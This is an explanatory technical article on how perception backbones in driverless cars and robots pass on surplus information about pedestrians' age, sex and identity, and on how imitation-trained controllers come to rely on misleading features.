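# Capability creep in perception modules: when a controller is given more features than its task requires

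## What a perception module passes to a controller

Robots, driverless cars and many camera systems have two main parts. A perception module turns raw sensor data into usable information and passes it to a controller, which uses it to choose actions such as braking or steering. Engineers increasingly build the perception module around a backbone, a large visual model already trained on a broad range of images, whose internal features serve many tasks. A backbone computes far more than any one task requires. Its output for a street scene may contain cues to a pedestrian's age, sex or skin tone, or enough detail to recognise the same person the next day, although the machine only has to avoid hitting anyone.

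A delivery robot that drives itself along pavements and across streets must keep clear of pedestrians. Its controller needs data on where each person is, how much room they take up and how they are moving, but not on their name or skin tone. Age is a harder case, since a small child may run into the road without warning.

*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes DrivoR, a planner for cars that the research laboratory of the car-parts supplier Valeo built on DINOv2, a general-purpose backbone from Meta. The backbone cuts pictures from four cameras into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. This produces about 16,000 lists, too many to process quickly, so the team gives the backbone 16 extra slots per camera, trains those slots to gather the information needed for planning, and drops the patches. The perception module then passes the controller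 64 lists of 384 numbers each. These lists are an embedding (or representation), the numbers by which a model describes an input to the components after it. The controller drafts 64 candidate paths, scores each for qualities such as safety, comfort and progress, and picks the best.

Training adjusts those 24,576 numbers until the paths are good, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them. Kirby and colleagues could match some of the front camera's slots to the car ahead, the traffic lights and the edge of the road. But the slots have no labels, and an engineer cannot tell from reading the numbers whether they include a pedestrian's age.

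### Three interfaces

Perception modules commonly pass on their results in one of three forms, including embeddings. The narrowest form is a list of objects. For the delivery robot, an entry might give the class "pedestrian", a position six metres ahead, a height of 1.75 metres and a speed of 1.3 metres per second towards the kerb. The list's designers decide in advance which personal attributes it can include. In *nuScenes* (2020), a public collection of driving scenes, the annotators used 23 classes and labelled adults, children, construction workers and police officers separately. The detection task merges all four into "pedestrian", so a detector that learns the task's classes has no label for age or occupation to pass on. The classes were merged because some had only a handful of examples, not to protect privacy. The same clean-up removed wheelchairs and pushchairs, which might well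 be useful for a careful controller to detect.

Even a short object list reveals some information about attributes it leaves out. A box 1.1 metres high probably contains a child, so height is a proxy, a permitted feature from which someone can infer a withheld attribute. Lists also get longer. The driverless-car company Waymo adds 14 key points of the body, from nose to ankles, to part of its public data, and says that they "don't identify specific individuals". They do show a person's proportions and, over successive frames, how that person walks. *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016), a dataset for studying how pedestrians and drivers interact, records the age and gender of the pedestrians in each clip, so developers have had data for such extra columns for a decade. But an object list includes such a column only if someone decides to add it.

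When a perception module passes on an embedding, nobody decides which details of the image it contains. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a picture survives in one. They left DINOv2 unchanged and trained a second network to redraw the original image from its output. They reached 0.49 on a standard measure of the statistical distance between redrawn and real images, where lower is better. A widely used autoencoder, a model built specifically to compress and restore pictures, reached 0.62. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, DINOv2 puts out 256 lists of 768 numbers, exactly as many numbers as the picture has colour values, which makes the result less surprising. An output that large can carry clothing, build and skin tone. However, the measure compares whole collections of images, so it does not establish that any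 particular face would be recognisable, and DrivoR's 64 lists leave much less room for such detail than the full output that Zheng and colleagues used.

The third interface is a description in words, which a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text and produces text) writes for the components after it. These descriptions can state personal attributes explicitly. *StateBridge* (Kyem, Dzinyela and colleagues, 2026) addresses a traffic-safety task that requires one caption about the pedestrian and one about the vehicle. Its sample pedestrian caption describes a man in his thirties, 170 centimetres tall, in a black shirt and light blue jeans. The vehicle caption repeats all these details as environmental conditions. The training data format requires them, and a software check protects terms for identity and clothing when the system merges captions from several models. The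 system analyses recorded video and does not control a vehicle, but a controller given such captions would also receive a fairly detailed physical description of a stranger.

Vision-language models also include such details without being asked. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL describe 3,346 scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. Their prompt asked for at most five sentences, with a focus on the pedestrian's movements, and told the model to refer to pedestrians only by that word. The descriptions still mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times.

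Developers' accounts suggest that commercial systems mix the three forms. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) calls learned embeddings a "rich interface between model components". Waymo keeps them because they let training signals flow through the entire system. It also produces objects, "semantic attributes" and road-map elements, which it uses to check the car's planned path while driving, run simulations and grade performance. A separate vision-language model handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows objects, two kinds of embedding and "text tokens" flowing towards the component that outputs driving actions.

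Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, keeps its modules more separate. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes perception, planning and actuation as layers that the company develops independently, rather than a single model that learns everything from pixels to steering. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the company's vision-language model sends "structured semantic guidance" to the planner and never controls the vehicle. Robot makers use embeddings too. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes X Square Robot's policy for robot arms, which passes 48 lists of numbers per camera view to the part that generates movements. Neither Waymo's nor Mobileye's account lists which attributes of people the system's semantic outputs include.

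A surplus feature is information that the controller receives but does not need for its task, such as the shirt colour in the caption or any trace of a pedestrian's sex in the robot's embedding. Capability creep is the growth in what a system can do, or in what people use it for, that surplus features make possible. It requires no new sensor or model. For example, a delivery company that wanted to count pedestrians by age group might find that its robots' embeddings already allow it.

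### Present, readable, acted on

In arguments about surplus features, people often conflate three conditions: an attribute is present in the representation, someone can read it out, and the controller acts on it.

Mutual information measures presence exactly. Written I(X;Y), it is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if X is the result of a fair coin toss, someone who hasn't seen the coin has one bit of uncertainty, which the answer to one yes-or-no question would remove. A friend then reports the result as Y. If the friend is always right, no uncertainty remains and I(X;Y) is 1 bit. If the friend guesses without looking, I(X;Y) is 0. If the friend is right nine times in ten for both heads and tails, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so I(X;Y) is 0.53 bits. An attribute A, such as whether a pedestrian is a child, is present in an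 embedding Z whenever I(A;Z) is above zero.

Being readable is a stricter condition, because mutual information does not measure how hard an attribute is to extract. An encrypted file and its key together contain the whole message, yet a simple program that looks for words in the file will find none. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small model that tries to predict the attribute from the embedding. If the probe succeeds, the attribute is readable by a model of that kind, but if it fails, a stronger one might still succeed. A refusal to answer is even weaker evidence than a failed probe. GPT-4o declined when Yoldas and colleagues asked it about the sex and ethnicity of pedestrians in images, but this does not show whether its internal representation held the information.

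One can test whether a controller acts on an attribute by changing the attribute, holding everything else fixed and watching the action. Yoldas and colleagues did this with text by removing personal details from 3,157 scene descriptions, inserting one characteristic at a time and asking language models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3 chose to stop in 92 percent of the scenes when the text gave no gender and in 61 percent when it called the pedestrian female. Llama-3.1 stopped at least 99.6 percent of the time for every disability label except "paralysed", where it stopped 95 percent of the time. Both models could read the inserted words, but the words changed their decisions by different amounts. The test used written scenes and models that weren't connected to a car, so the percentages are weak evidence of how any vehicle on the road behaves. They do show that a model's ability to read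 an attribute doesn't determine how much it acts on that attribute.

A controller can also make almost no use of the visual information it receives. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a driving model that normally receives a camera image and a text record of the car's own recent motion. When the image was removed, the average error of the predicted path on recorded drives rose only from 0.311 to 0.333 metres, or 7.1 percent. In simulation, where the model's decisions affect what happens next, the safety score fell by 14.6 percent, and in one scenario the model no longer slowed down for a stationary car. The 14.6 percent figure needs some caution, because shuffling blocks of the image's features raised the same score by 8 percent. An auditor who found a pedestrian's sex in this model's visual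 features would therefore have learned very little about its driving, at least on the recorded drives.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory provides one firm link between what perception passes on and what a controller can do. Suppose a second friend hears only the first friend's call and repeats it, also correctly nine times in ten. The final call matches the coin 82 percent of the time, and the mutual information falls from 0.53 to 0.32 bits. Nothing the second friend did with the call could have raised it above 0.53.

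The general statement is the data-processing inequality. If an attribute A influences an embedding Z, and an action U depends on A only through Z, then I(A;U) ≤ I(A;Z). The proof splits the information that Z and U jointly carry about A in two ways, giving I(A;Z) + I(A;U|Z) = I(A;U) + I(A;Z|U), where the bar means "once the variable after it is known". The term I(A;U|Z) is zero because U depends on A only through Z, and I(A;Z|U) cannot be negative, so I(A;U) ≤ I(A;Z).

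A later step therefore cannot recover what an earlier step discarded. A network that redraws a sharp face from a poor embedding fills in the missing detail from other faces in its training data, so that detail is not evidence about this person. If the robot's perception module passes on no information about sex, the controller cannot treat men and women differently, whatever its training rewarded. This guarantee is the main reason to use input restriction, which is any method that limits what the controller receives rather than training it how to behave.

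However, the inequality is guaranteed only if Z includes everything that reaches the controller, so it may fail if a second camera or a stored map bypasses the restricted channel. Proxies also count. As long as the object list includes height, I(A;Z) for age is above zero. The inequality sets only an upper limit on the information available to the controller, and a high limit does not mean that the controller uses any of it. Later steps cannot add information, but they can make information that was hard to extract much easier to read.

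### Three harms

Surplus features can do harm in three ways, each under different conditions. The first is that the controller treats people differently, for instance by giving way to some pedestrians less often than to others. This can happen only if the controller acts on the attribute that distinguishes them or on a proxy for it.

In the second, an outsider learns something private. This can happen even if the controller ignores the attribute, as long as the outsider can read it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation*, studied cars that share embeddings so that each can see around obstacles. A receiving car could rebuild another car's camera picture well enough to show the type and colour of nearby vehicles, which would help somebody who wanted to track a police car. The rebuilt pictures were rough, scoring 0.35 on a measure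 of structural similarity where an identical copy scores 1, so they are far from being evidence that faces leak this way.

The third harm arises when the owner adopts a new use, as when the delivery company starts counting passers-by by age. In studies of law and surveillance, the wider pattern has an older name, function creep. It requires a readable attribute and a decision by people, but no change in how the robot drives. Narrowing the controller's input therefore most directly affects the first harm. The other two depend on what the perception module stores and shares, including anything the controller never receives.

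### Why engineers choose general-purpose backbones

The most obvious reason to give a controller learned features is performance. Kirby and colleagues trained DrivoR from three starting points and compared a driving score that combines collisions, near-misses, staying on the road, progress and comfort. DrivoR scored 70.1 with a randomly initialized backbone, 87.5 with one pretrained on ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs), and 90.0 with DINOv2. Chen and colleagues found a large benefit from DINOv2 for robot arms too. Learning directly from camera features also avoids the cost of drawing three-dimensional boxes by hand around every object. Another reason is that a fixed list of classes omits anything its designers did not anticipate, such as a burning vehicle.

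The advantage is not universal. On driving data from Waymo, *Efficient Multi-Camera Tokenization with Triplanes for End-to-End Driving* (2025) reports much worse planning from a DINOv2-based encoder than from one built around the geometry of the scene. *S2Planner* (2026), which uses the newer DINOv3, cautions that only controlled tests can establish what pretrained features contribute to planning. DrivoR's twenty-point advantage comes from comparing whole backbones. The experiment did not measure the score with cues to age or sex removed, so it offers no evidence that better driving depends on them.

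## Why visual backbones encode identity, age and sex without being asked

A general-purpose backbone usually learns without labels for a person's sex, age or identity, yet probes can often recover these attributes from its features. This happens partly because the network relies on simple visual features that are also useful for many other tasks. Common training methods also reward a backbone for telling pictures apart, and pictures often differ in the people they show.

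### Features that serve more than one label

A simple example is a small network that classifies photographs of faces as male or female. Its first layer responds to edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into larger shapes, such as a hairline or a jaw, and the last layer before the output represents the face as 64 numbers. The network then computes one weighted sum of those numbers and outputs "male" if the sum is above zero. During training, an algorithm compares the outputs with the correct labels and adjusts every layer to reduce the errors.

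The errors depend on the 64 numbers only through that weighted sum, so the label constrains one direction in a 64-dimensional space and leaves the other 63 free. Those 63 directions carry whatever else the earlier layers detect, and the edges and colours that reveal a jawline also reveal skin tone and the shape of the eyes.

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) named this effect overlearning, meaning that a model trained for one simple objective also learns to recognise sensitive attributes that the objective does not include. They trained a network much like the one above to classify gender in about 23,000 face pictures, each shrunk to 50 by 50 pixels, and it was right 90.4 percent of the time. They then trained a probe to predict race from the network's last 64 numbers. The probe was right 62.2 percent of the time, compared with 42.5 percent for always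 guessing the most common race. Race and gender were almost unrelated in the data, so the probe could not have relied on gender to predict race.

A repeat of the test used 74,000 pictures of 500 people. The probe identified the right person 33.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for guessing. It had been trained on other labelled pictures of the same people, so the result applies only to people in its training data.

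In a further experiment, Song and Shmatikov trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and probed them with pictures of all four races. The probes identified race correctly 60.8 to 62.0 percent of the time. Each classifier had seen only one race during training, so racial differences could not have helped it classify gender. Its general features for describing faces must have been enough for the probes to identify race.

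A probe on the raw pixels, or on an untrained network, might also have beaten guessing, so the probe results show that race remains readable after training on gender, but not that this training makes race easier to read. Song and Shmatikov provide better evidence on that point by reusing the gender classifier for a new task. They retrained it to recognise identity, using 2 to 10 percent as many pictures as the original training, and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The reused network was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate. For race the advantage was smaller, between 0.3 and 4.7 points. This is a small-scale example of capability creep, since learning one task made an unrelated one easier to add.

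To find out where the shared features arise, they compared the layers of a gender classifier with those of networks trained on race or identity. The lower layers became very similar early in training. They also suspect that varied data makes overlearning worse. A gender classifier trained on pictures of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on as many pictures of 50 people. If they are right, a backbone trained on hundreds of millions of varied pictures should overlearn much more than these small networks, although their experiments were far smaller than that. They also tried to remove the unwanted attributes, with limited success.

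### Training that rewards telling pictures apart

Most backbones learn from pictures that nobody has sorted into categories. In contrastive learning, a common method, the training algorithm takes a batch of pictures, makes two altered copies of each (by cropping or recolouring, for example) and trains the network to match every copy with its partner. For one copy, the training error is

L = −ln [ exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)) ]

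where s₁ is the similarity between its embedding and that of its true partner, and s₂ to sₙ are its similarities to the wrong candidates. If there are two candidates and both seem equally similar, the fraction is one half and the error is 0.69. If the true partner scores higher by 2, the error falls to 0.13. Now suppose that both candidates show one person on the same grey pavement. The background cannot separate them, so the error will fall only if the embeddings record some difference between the people, such as their clothes, build, age or sex.

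The network needs more detail about each picture when batches are larger. To pick the right partner out of 4,096 candidates every time, it needs at least 12 bits of information about the picture, because 2¹² = 4,096. A person's recorded sex supplies at most one of those bits, so the network has to use many other details too.

OpenAI's CLIP, one of the most widely used backbones, applies the same principle to 400 million pictures and their captions. Captions mention men, women and children and name celebrities, so here the training data rewards these distinctions directly. The DINO family, which includes the DINOv2 backbone in DrivoR, trains without captions or wrong candidates. One copy of the network sees part of a picture and learns to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy that sees another part. Features that stay constant across a picture, as a pedestrian's skin tone and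 clothing often do, help with this matching.

However, none of these methods explicitly rewards recognising the same person in two separate photographs. Contrastive learning treats a second photograph of someone as another wrong candidate. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) make this point about brain scans in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, and tested whether embeddings nevertheless reveal which scans belong to the same patient. They tested five pretrained models on two collections, one of 150 people and one of 69, with repeat scans weeks to years apart. For each scan, they looked for the most similar embedding among all the others.

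With the best model, that embedding came from the same patient 92.1 percent of the time in the larger collection and 99.7 percent in the smaller one. Guessing would have succeeded about 1 percent of the time. A DINO model trained only on ordinary photographs reached 82.4 and 98.7 percent. But brains are very distinctive, and 15 hand-picked anatomical measurements did about as well (75.0 and 99.9 percent), so these figures would probably not apply to people in coats seen from across a road.

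Bajar and colleagues also trained probes to read the patient's recorded sex, and tested them on patients left out of training. The best results were 90.9 and 95.5 percent, where guessing gives 50. The lowest were 67.7 and 69.5 percent, from the model that was best at linking patients. A model built to outline organs linked patients in the larger collection only 13.9 percent of the time, but revealed their sex 86.3 percent of the time. A model can therefore score low on identity and still reveal sex. The models differed in design, training data and image preparation as well as training objective, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the different results.

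### Matching faces at a fixed error rate

Identity needs a stricter test than sex, because a system that looks for one person must reject a great many others. A face matcher scores the similarity of two pictures and accepts them as the same person if the score passes a threshold. The true accept rate is the share of same-person pairs that it accepts. The false accept rate is the share of different-person pairs, called impostor pairs, that it accepts. A lower threshold raises both, so a true accept rate means little without its false accept rate. If the delivery company compared today's passer-by with 10,000 strangers from yesterday, a false accept rate of 1 percent would produce about 100 wrong matches, and a rate of 0.01 percent would produce about one.

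In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (April 2026), George, Yeh and colleagues used the stricter of these settings to audit CLIP, DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and SSCD, a model for finding copied images. For comparison, they included two face-recognition models, ArcFace and AdaFace. They trained a linear probe for each model on 320 people, set the threshold on 80 others and tested it on a further 80. They also tried a more flexible, non-linear probe. The pictures, 20 per person, came from two public collections of faces, CelebA and VGGFace2. The ranges below cover probes trained on one, four and sixteen pictures per person.

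| True accept rate at a target false accept rate of 0.01% | CelebA-20, linear probe | CelebA-20, non-linear probe | VGGFace2-20, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16.4–19.8% | 18.3–26.9% | 3.5–14.1% |
| DINOv2 | 4.5–5.7% | 1.4–3.8% | 1.5–5.0% |
| DINOv3 | 4.5–6.8% | 2.2–5.9% | 3.1–9.6% |
| SSCD | 6.6–9.8% | 2.4–5.8% | 1.2–4.5% |
| ArcFace | 93.7–94.0% | 90.9–92.8% | 70.7–80.1% |
| AdaFace | 93.6–94.2% | 91.2–93.0% | 31.5–66.1% |

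George and colleagues describe the identity information that a linear probe can extract from the general-purpose models as "minimal". That is fair in comparison with face recognition, but not with guessing. At a false accept rate of 0.01 percent, a matcher that accepted pairs at random would also have a true accept rate of 0.01 percent. DINOv2's rate of 4.5 percent is 450 times that, and CLIP's is more than 1,600 times.

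The authors work for Persona Identities, an identity-verification company. They write that privacy rules create demand for image models that can detect fraud without being explicitly biometric, so a low estimate of leakage suits their employer. That makes it worth looking closely at how they made the measurements, but it doesn't justify dismissing them.

The CelebA-20 test had only about 6,400 impostor pairs, so a single mistake gives a false accept rate of 0.016 percent, and the test cannot resolve its target of 0.01 percent. Even if a probe made no mistakes on 6,400 independent pairs, one could only be 95 percent confident that its real false accept rate was below about 0.05 percent, five times the target. The true accept rates are also unstable. In a separate experiment on the same collection, again with sixteen pictures per person, George and colleagues measured 7.3 percent for the unaltered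 CLIP embeddings, compared with 19.8 percent in their main result. Even AdaFace, which was built to recognise faces, reached only 31.5 percent in one VGGFace2 setting. This suggests that the procedure can miss identity information that is certainly there.

These problems affect the exact numbers more than the overall conclusions. Even if the real false accept rate was 0.05 percent, DINOv2 did about 90 times better than guessing, and the gap between the general-purpose models and ArcFace is much too large to be due to sampling chance. CLIP's lead over the DINO models on CelebA-20 grew with the non-linear probe, but CLIP did not lead consistently on VGGFace2.

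The results look very different at a looser threshold. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) covers 41 vision-language models and reports a true accept rate of 96.77 percent at a false accept rate of 1 percent, with no extra training. The two results aren't directly comparable, because this threshold allows a hundred times as many false matches and the images came from a third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). This accuracy would be poor for finding one stranger in a city, but it might be good enough for checking whether a person at the door is one of five regular customers.

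George and colleagues also tried to rebuild faces from embeddings, using four published methods. They counted a rebuilt face as a success when a separate face-recognition model matched it to the original person. Success rates were 67 to 100 percent for ArcFace embeddings. They never exceeded 9 percent for general-purpose embeddings, and some of those successes may be chance, because the check used a fairly lenient threshold. So even when a backbone holds enough detail to redraw a whole scene well, as DINOv2 does, today's methods may be unable to recover a recognisable face from its summary of a picture.

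### Reading one embedding through another

An outsider who obtains an embedding can read attributes from it without training a probe on labelled examples of each one. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) used a single matrix W to translate the embeddings of face-recognition models into the feature spaces of CLIP and similar models, which can compare pictures with words. They embedded the same photographs in both systems, subtracted the average from each set of embeddings, and chose the W that minimises the sum of ‖aW − c‖² over the photographs, where a is a photograph's centred face embedding and c is its centred CLIP embedding. Fitting W takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor and needs no labels for sex, age or any other attribute.

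They then searched the translated embeddings with nine phrases covering age, sex and ethnicity, such as "a photo of a man" and "an old person", and scored how highly the matching faces ranked, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The best translated embeddings scored 0.765 in CLIP's space, almost the same as the 0.767 of CLIP's own embeddings, while a random matrix scored 0.289. Face-recognition models learn only from identity labels, but sex and ethnicity help to distinguish people, so it makes sense that the models' embeddings retain both.

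Other searches were for eyeglasses, smiles and hair colour, which can change between photographs of the same person and which a face-recognition model ideally does not encode. The translated embeddings still scored 0.542, compared with 0.555 for CLIP. Both scores are averages over 22 searches, so they do not show how well any single attribute was preserved.

Rubab and colleagues also compared translated embeddings with a list of 500 celebrity names. Translated embeddings from the best source model gave the right name for 63.0 percent of pictures, none of which showed people used to fit the matrix. CLIP's own embeddings gave the right name for 88.7 percent, and guessing would give 0.2 percent. But this works mainly for famous people. In a similar test on LFW, CLIP correctly named 87.1 percent of pictures of people with more than 50 photographs in the collection, and 16.0 percent for people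 with only one. Naming people is also harder when many of them are not on the list. With half of them missing, and a threshold that wrongly named 1 percent of the missing ones, CLIP correctly named 55.5 percent of the pictures of listed people. This method poses little risk to an ordinary pedestrian, although a company could still compare the pedestrian's embedding with one it had stored earlier.

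The same kind of translation works between general-purpose models. In *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a matrix to map embeddings from CLIP and from commercial services such as Google's Gemini and Cohere into a space of their own choosing. They then recovered tags for the objects in a picture, their properties and their relations, and a language model turned the tags into sentences. They had no access to the internals of the original models, but they needed some matched pairs of embeddings to fit the matrix. They tested everyday scenes rather than personal attributes. Still, a company cannot count on an undocumented format to protect the embeddings it stores.

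### What vision-language models volunteer

A vision-language model can state in plain text the attributes that can be read from its features, and how often it does so depends on its training as well as on those features. In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) asked three open models one direct question about age, gender, race, eye colour or weight for each of 400 photographs. LLaVA-1.5 refused 2.8 percent of the questions, Qwen2.5-VL 9.0 percent and InternVL3 53.7 percent. All three are small models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

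InternVL3 declined 99.5 percent of questions about weight, 76.4 percent of those about race and 72.7 percent of those about age, but only 15.4 percent of those about eye colour and 8.4 percent of those about gender. The photographs were the same kind for every question, so the most likely explanation is that its developers trained it to treat some subjects as sensitive. These rates measure how often the model answered, not how accurately, because Xing and colleagues did not record anyone's true age or race and counted any answer other than a refusal as a disclosure.

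They also asked the models for general descriptions, such as of the activity in the picture, and counted words like "elderly", "woman" and "slim" in the replies. They wanted to reduce such mentions by adding faint noise to the photographs, so they report the reduction but not how often the models mentioned each attribute before the noise was added. Gender was the hardest to suppress. They point out that a description can easily leave out eye colour, but almost any sentence about a person tends to include "he", "she", "man" or "woman". This may help explain why Qwen3-VL sometimes mentioned pedestrians' sex against its instructions in the study by Yoldas and colleagues.

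Race is harder to assess, because people disagree about what a picture reveals. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) had volunteers and models judge which of 22 private attributes someone could infer from each of 65 pictures. Agreement exceeded 90 percent for attributes such as medical or financial information, but was only 55 to 68 percent for race, emotional state and lifestyle. Models generally reported more private attributes than people did, but they under-reported race and ethnicity by about a quarter. A caption that leaves out race is therefore weak evidence that the model's features don't encode it. When a probe predicts race with 62 percent accuracy, some of the error may come from the labels.

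### From portraits to street scenes

Sex is the easiest of these attributes to read and a stranger's identity is the hardest, partly because they require different amounts of information. A binary record of sex contains at most one bit, while picking one person out of 10,000 takes more than 13 bits. Age is probably much closer to sex than to identity in difficulty, but the evidence on age is weaker because the search scores of Rubab and colleagues average it together with sex and ethnicity.

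Nearly all the embedding results about people come from brain scans or from pictures in which a face fills much of the frame. A pedestrian's face is usually far smaller. At 20 pixels per degree, a face 16 centimetres wide covers about 31 pixels at six metres and nine at twenty, while even the tiny pictures in the overlearning experiments were 50 pixels wide. A nine-pixel face may reveal skin tone but is unlikely to identify anyone, so face results probably overstate how well a street camera's embeddings reveal identity through the face.

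They may understate what the rest of the body reveals. Build, hair, clothing and gait can remain visible when the face is not, and general-purpose embeddings depend heavily on what surrounds the face. George and colleagues swapped faces between photographs to test whether an embedding lies closer to the same person in a new setting or to a different person in the same setting. With general-purpose models, it lay closer to the different person even when very little background was visible. Even identity embeddings retain some information about the setting. Song and Shmatikov trained a network to recognise people from cropped heads, and a probe could then tell whether two heads came from the same photograph 88.0 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for guessing.

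A robot might therefore easily recognise someone an hour later in the same red coat, but fail the next day when the person wears a blue one. Testing this would require pictures of the same pedestrians on several days, in different clothes and at realistic distances, which none of these experiments used. Xing and colleagues state that they did not test surveillance footage.

The test would also have to examine the embedding that reaches the controller, not just the backbone's usual output. In a planner such as DrivoR, training on driving might remove information about a pedestrian's sex because it doesn't help with driving. It might also make age easier to read from the embedding, if children step off the kerb more often than adults and the planner drives better when it can tell them apart.

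## How a controller comes to act on features it did not need

Many driving controllers learn by imitation. Engineers record a car's camera images and its human driver's actions, then train a network to predict the actions from the images. The recordings don't include the driver's reasons, so training favours any feature that helps predict an action such as braking, even if that feature had nothing to do with why the driver braked.

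### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, in which two hypothetical controllers are trained on the same drives. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

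Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each, and the brake light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A controller that copies the light is wrong on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, which makes 20 errors, or 98 percent accuracy. Recognising pedestrians and red lights is much harder, and a network that tries to do so may be only 90 percent accurate early in training. Training pushes the network towards whatever reduces its errors fastest, which is copying the brake light. Once it does that, it can learn anything else only from the 20 frames it still gets wrong, and only ten of those show the driver starting to brake.

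In the recordings, the brake light only accompanied braking, but the controller uses it to determine whether to brake. Once the controller is driving the car, the light depends on the controller's actions. If the light is off, the controller does not brake, so the light stays off.

The light was such a good predictor only because it shared a cause with the driver's present action. A pedestrian in the road a moment ago made the driver brake, which turned on the light. The same pedestrian is usually still there and makes the driver keep braking. In the causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, no arrow runs from the light to the driver's present action. The shared cause, called a confounder, is the previous situation and what the driver did in it.

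Intervening on the light and the pedestrian separately shows which one causes the driver to brake. If someone switched the light on by hand, a human driver would ignore it, but if the pedestrian left the road, the driver would stop braking. P(brake | light on) is high in the recordings, but P(brake | do(light on)), the probability of braking when someone switches the light on, is no higher than the driver's usual rate of braking. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a controller can predict the driver's response to such interventions only if it has learned which features cause the driver's actions.

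According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), a controller comes to rely on a misleading feature only if the feature correlates with the right action and is easier to learn than the true cause. The controller can then adopt that feature even if the true cause would predict the right action better.

### More information, worse control

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained controllers with and without the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Controllers that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the controller that saw the previous action was better at predicting demonstrations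 left out of training but worse at playing.

They also reproduce results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained with two controllers in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Both received an overhead view of the scene, and one also received the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the demonstrator (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
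| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary so much that their ranges overlap, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But all three measures of driving got worse with history, while the prediction error improved. An engineer who chose between these controllers by their error on recorded drives would pick the one that drives worse. The explanation is less certain than the result, because Wang's team did not attribute the difference to causal confusion and the car's path contains information besides its previous actions.

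### Choosing which features to use

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that first describes each observation as n separate features. Any of them might be a true cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, more than a billion for 30 features. They train one network on all the subsets rather than a controller for each. For every training example, a random mask sets some features to zero, and the network also receives the mask, which indicates the missing features. After training, the network can act as the controller for any subset, depending on the mask.

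The second step is to find the best mask by intervening. The researchers let the network act under different masks and record the total reward, or they ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the network's actions differ most between masks. To avoid trying every mask, they assume each feature adds to or subtracts from success independently, and estimate one weight per feature.

On the two control tasks, the method found the true causes within tens of test runs. In Pong and one other game, it did as well as a controller that had never seen the previous action. Asking the demonstrator did not work for the games.

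The method needs features that each stand for one thing. When the researchers deliberately mixed up the features of one task, the average score fell from −137 to −145 with test runs and from −140 to −165 with questions to the demonstrator. This requirement is a serious obstacle for controllers that receive embeddings, because no single number in an embedding stands for the brake light or a pedestrian's age. Test runs can also do harm on a public street, unlike in Pong, so a driving version would need a good simulator.

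The masks alone don't seem to solve the problem. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports results for a version of the method that skips the test runs, on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen. That version averaged 71.7, compared with 73.2 for ordinary imitation, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100.

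### Remedies that need no test runs

The same paper introduces OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training so that the controller cannot depend on any one of them. It averaged 105.6 on these games. The median improved much less, from 44.1 to 51.2, so a few games account for much of the gain.

In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where human demonstrators looked while playing games or driving, and added a penalty to the training error when the network's activity fell elsewhere in the picture. In games with the previous action on screen, this raised scores by an average of 27.1 percent over ordinary imitation. In a driving simulator, the gain was about 8 percent. They note that the method does not address controllers that copy their own earlier actions over time.

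Both methods depend on where things are in the image. They work for a dashboard light, which is in a different place from the pedestrian. They would help much less with a pedestrian's skin tone or sex, because the cues to these are in the same pixels as the person the car must avoid, and the demonstrator looks straight at that person.

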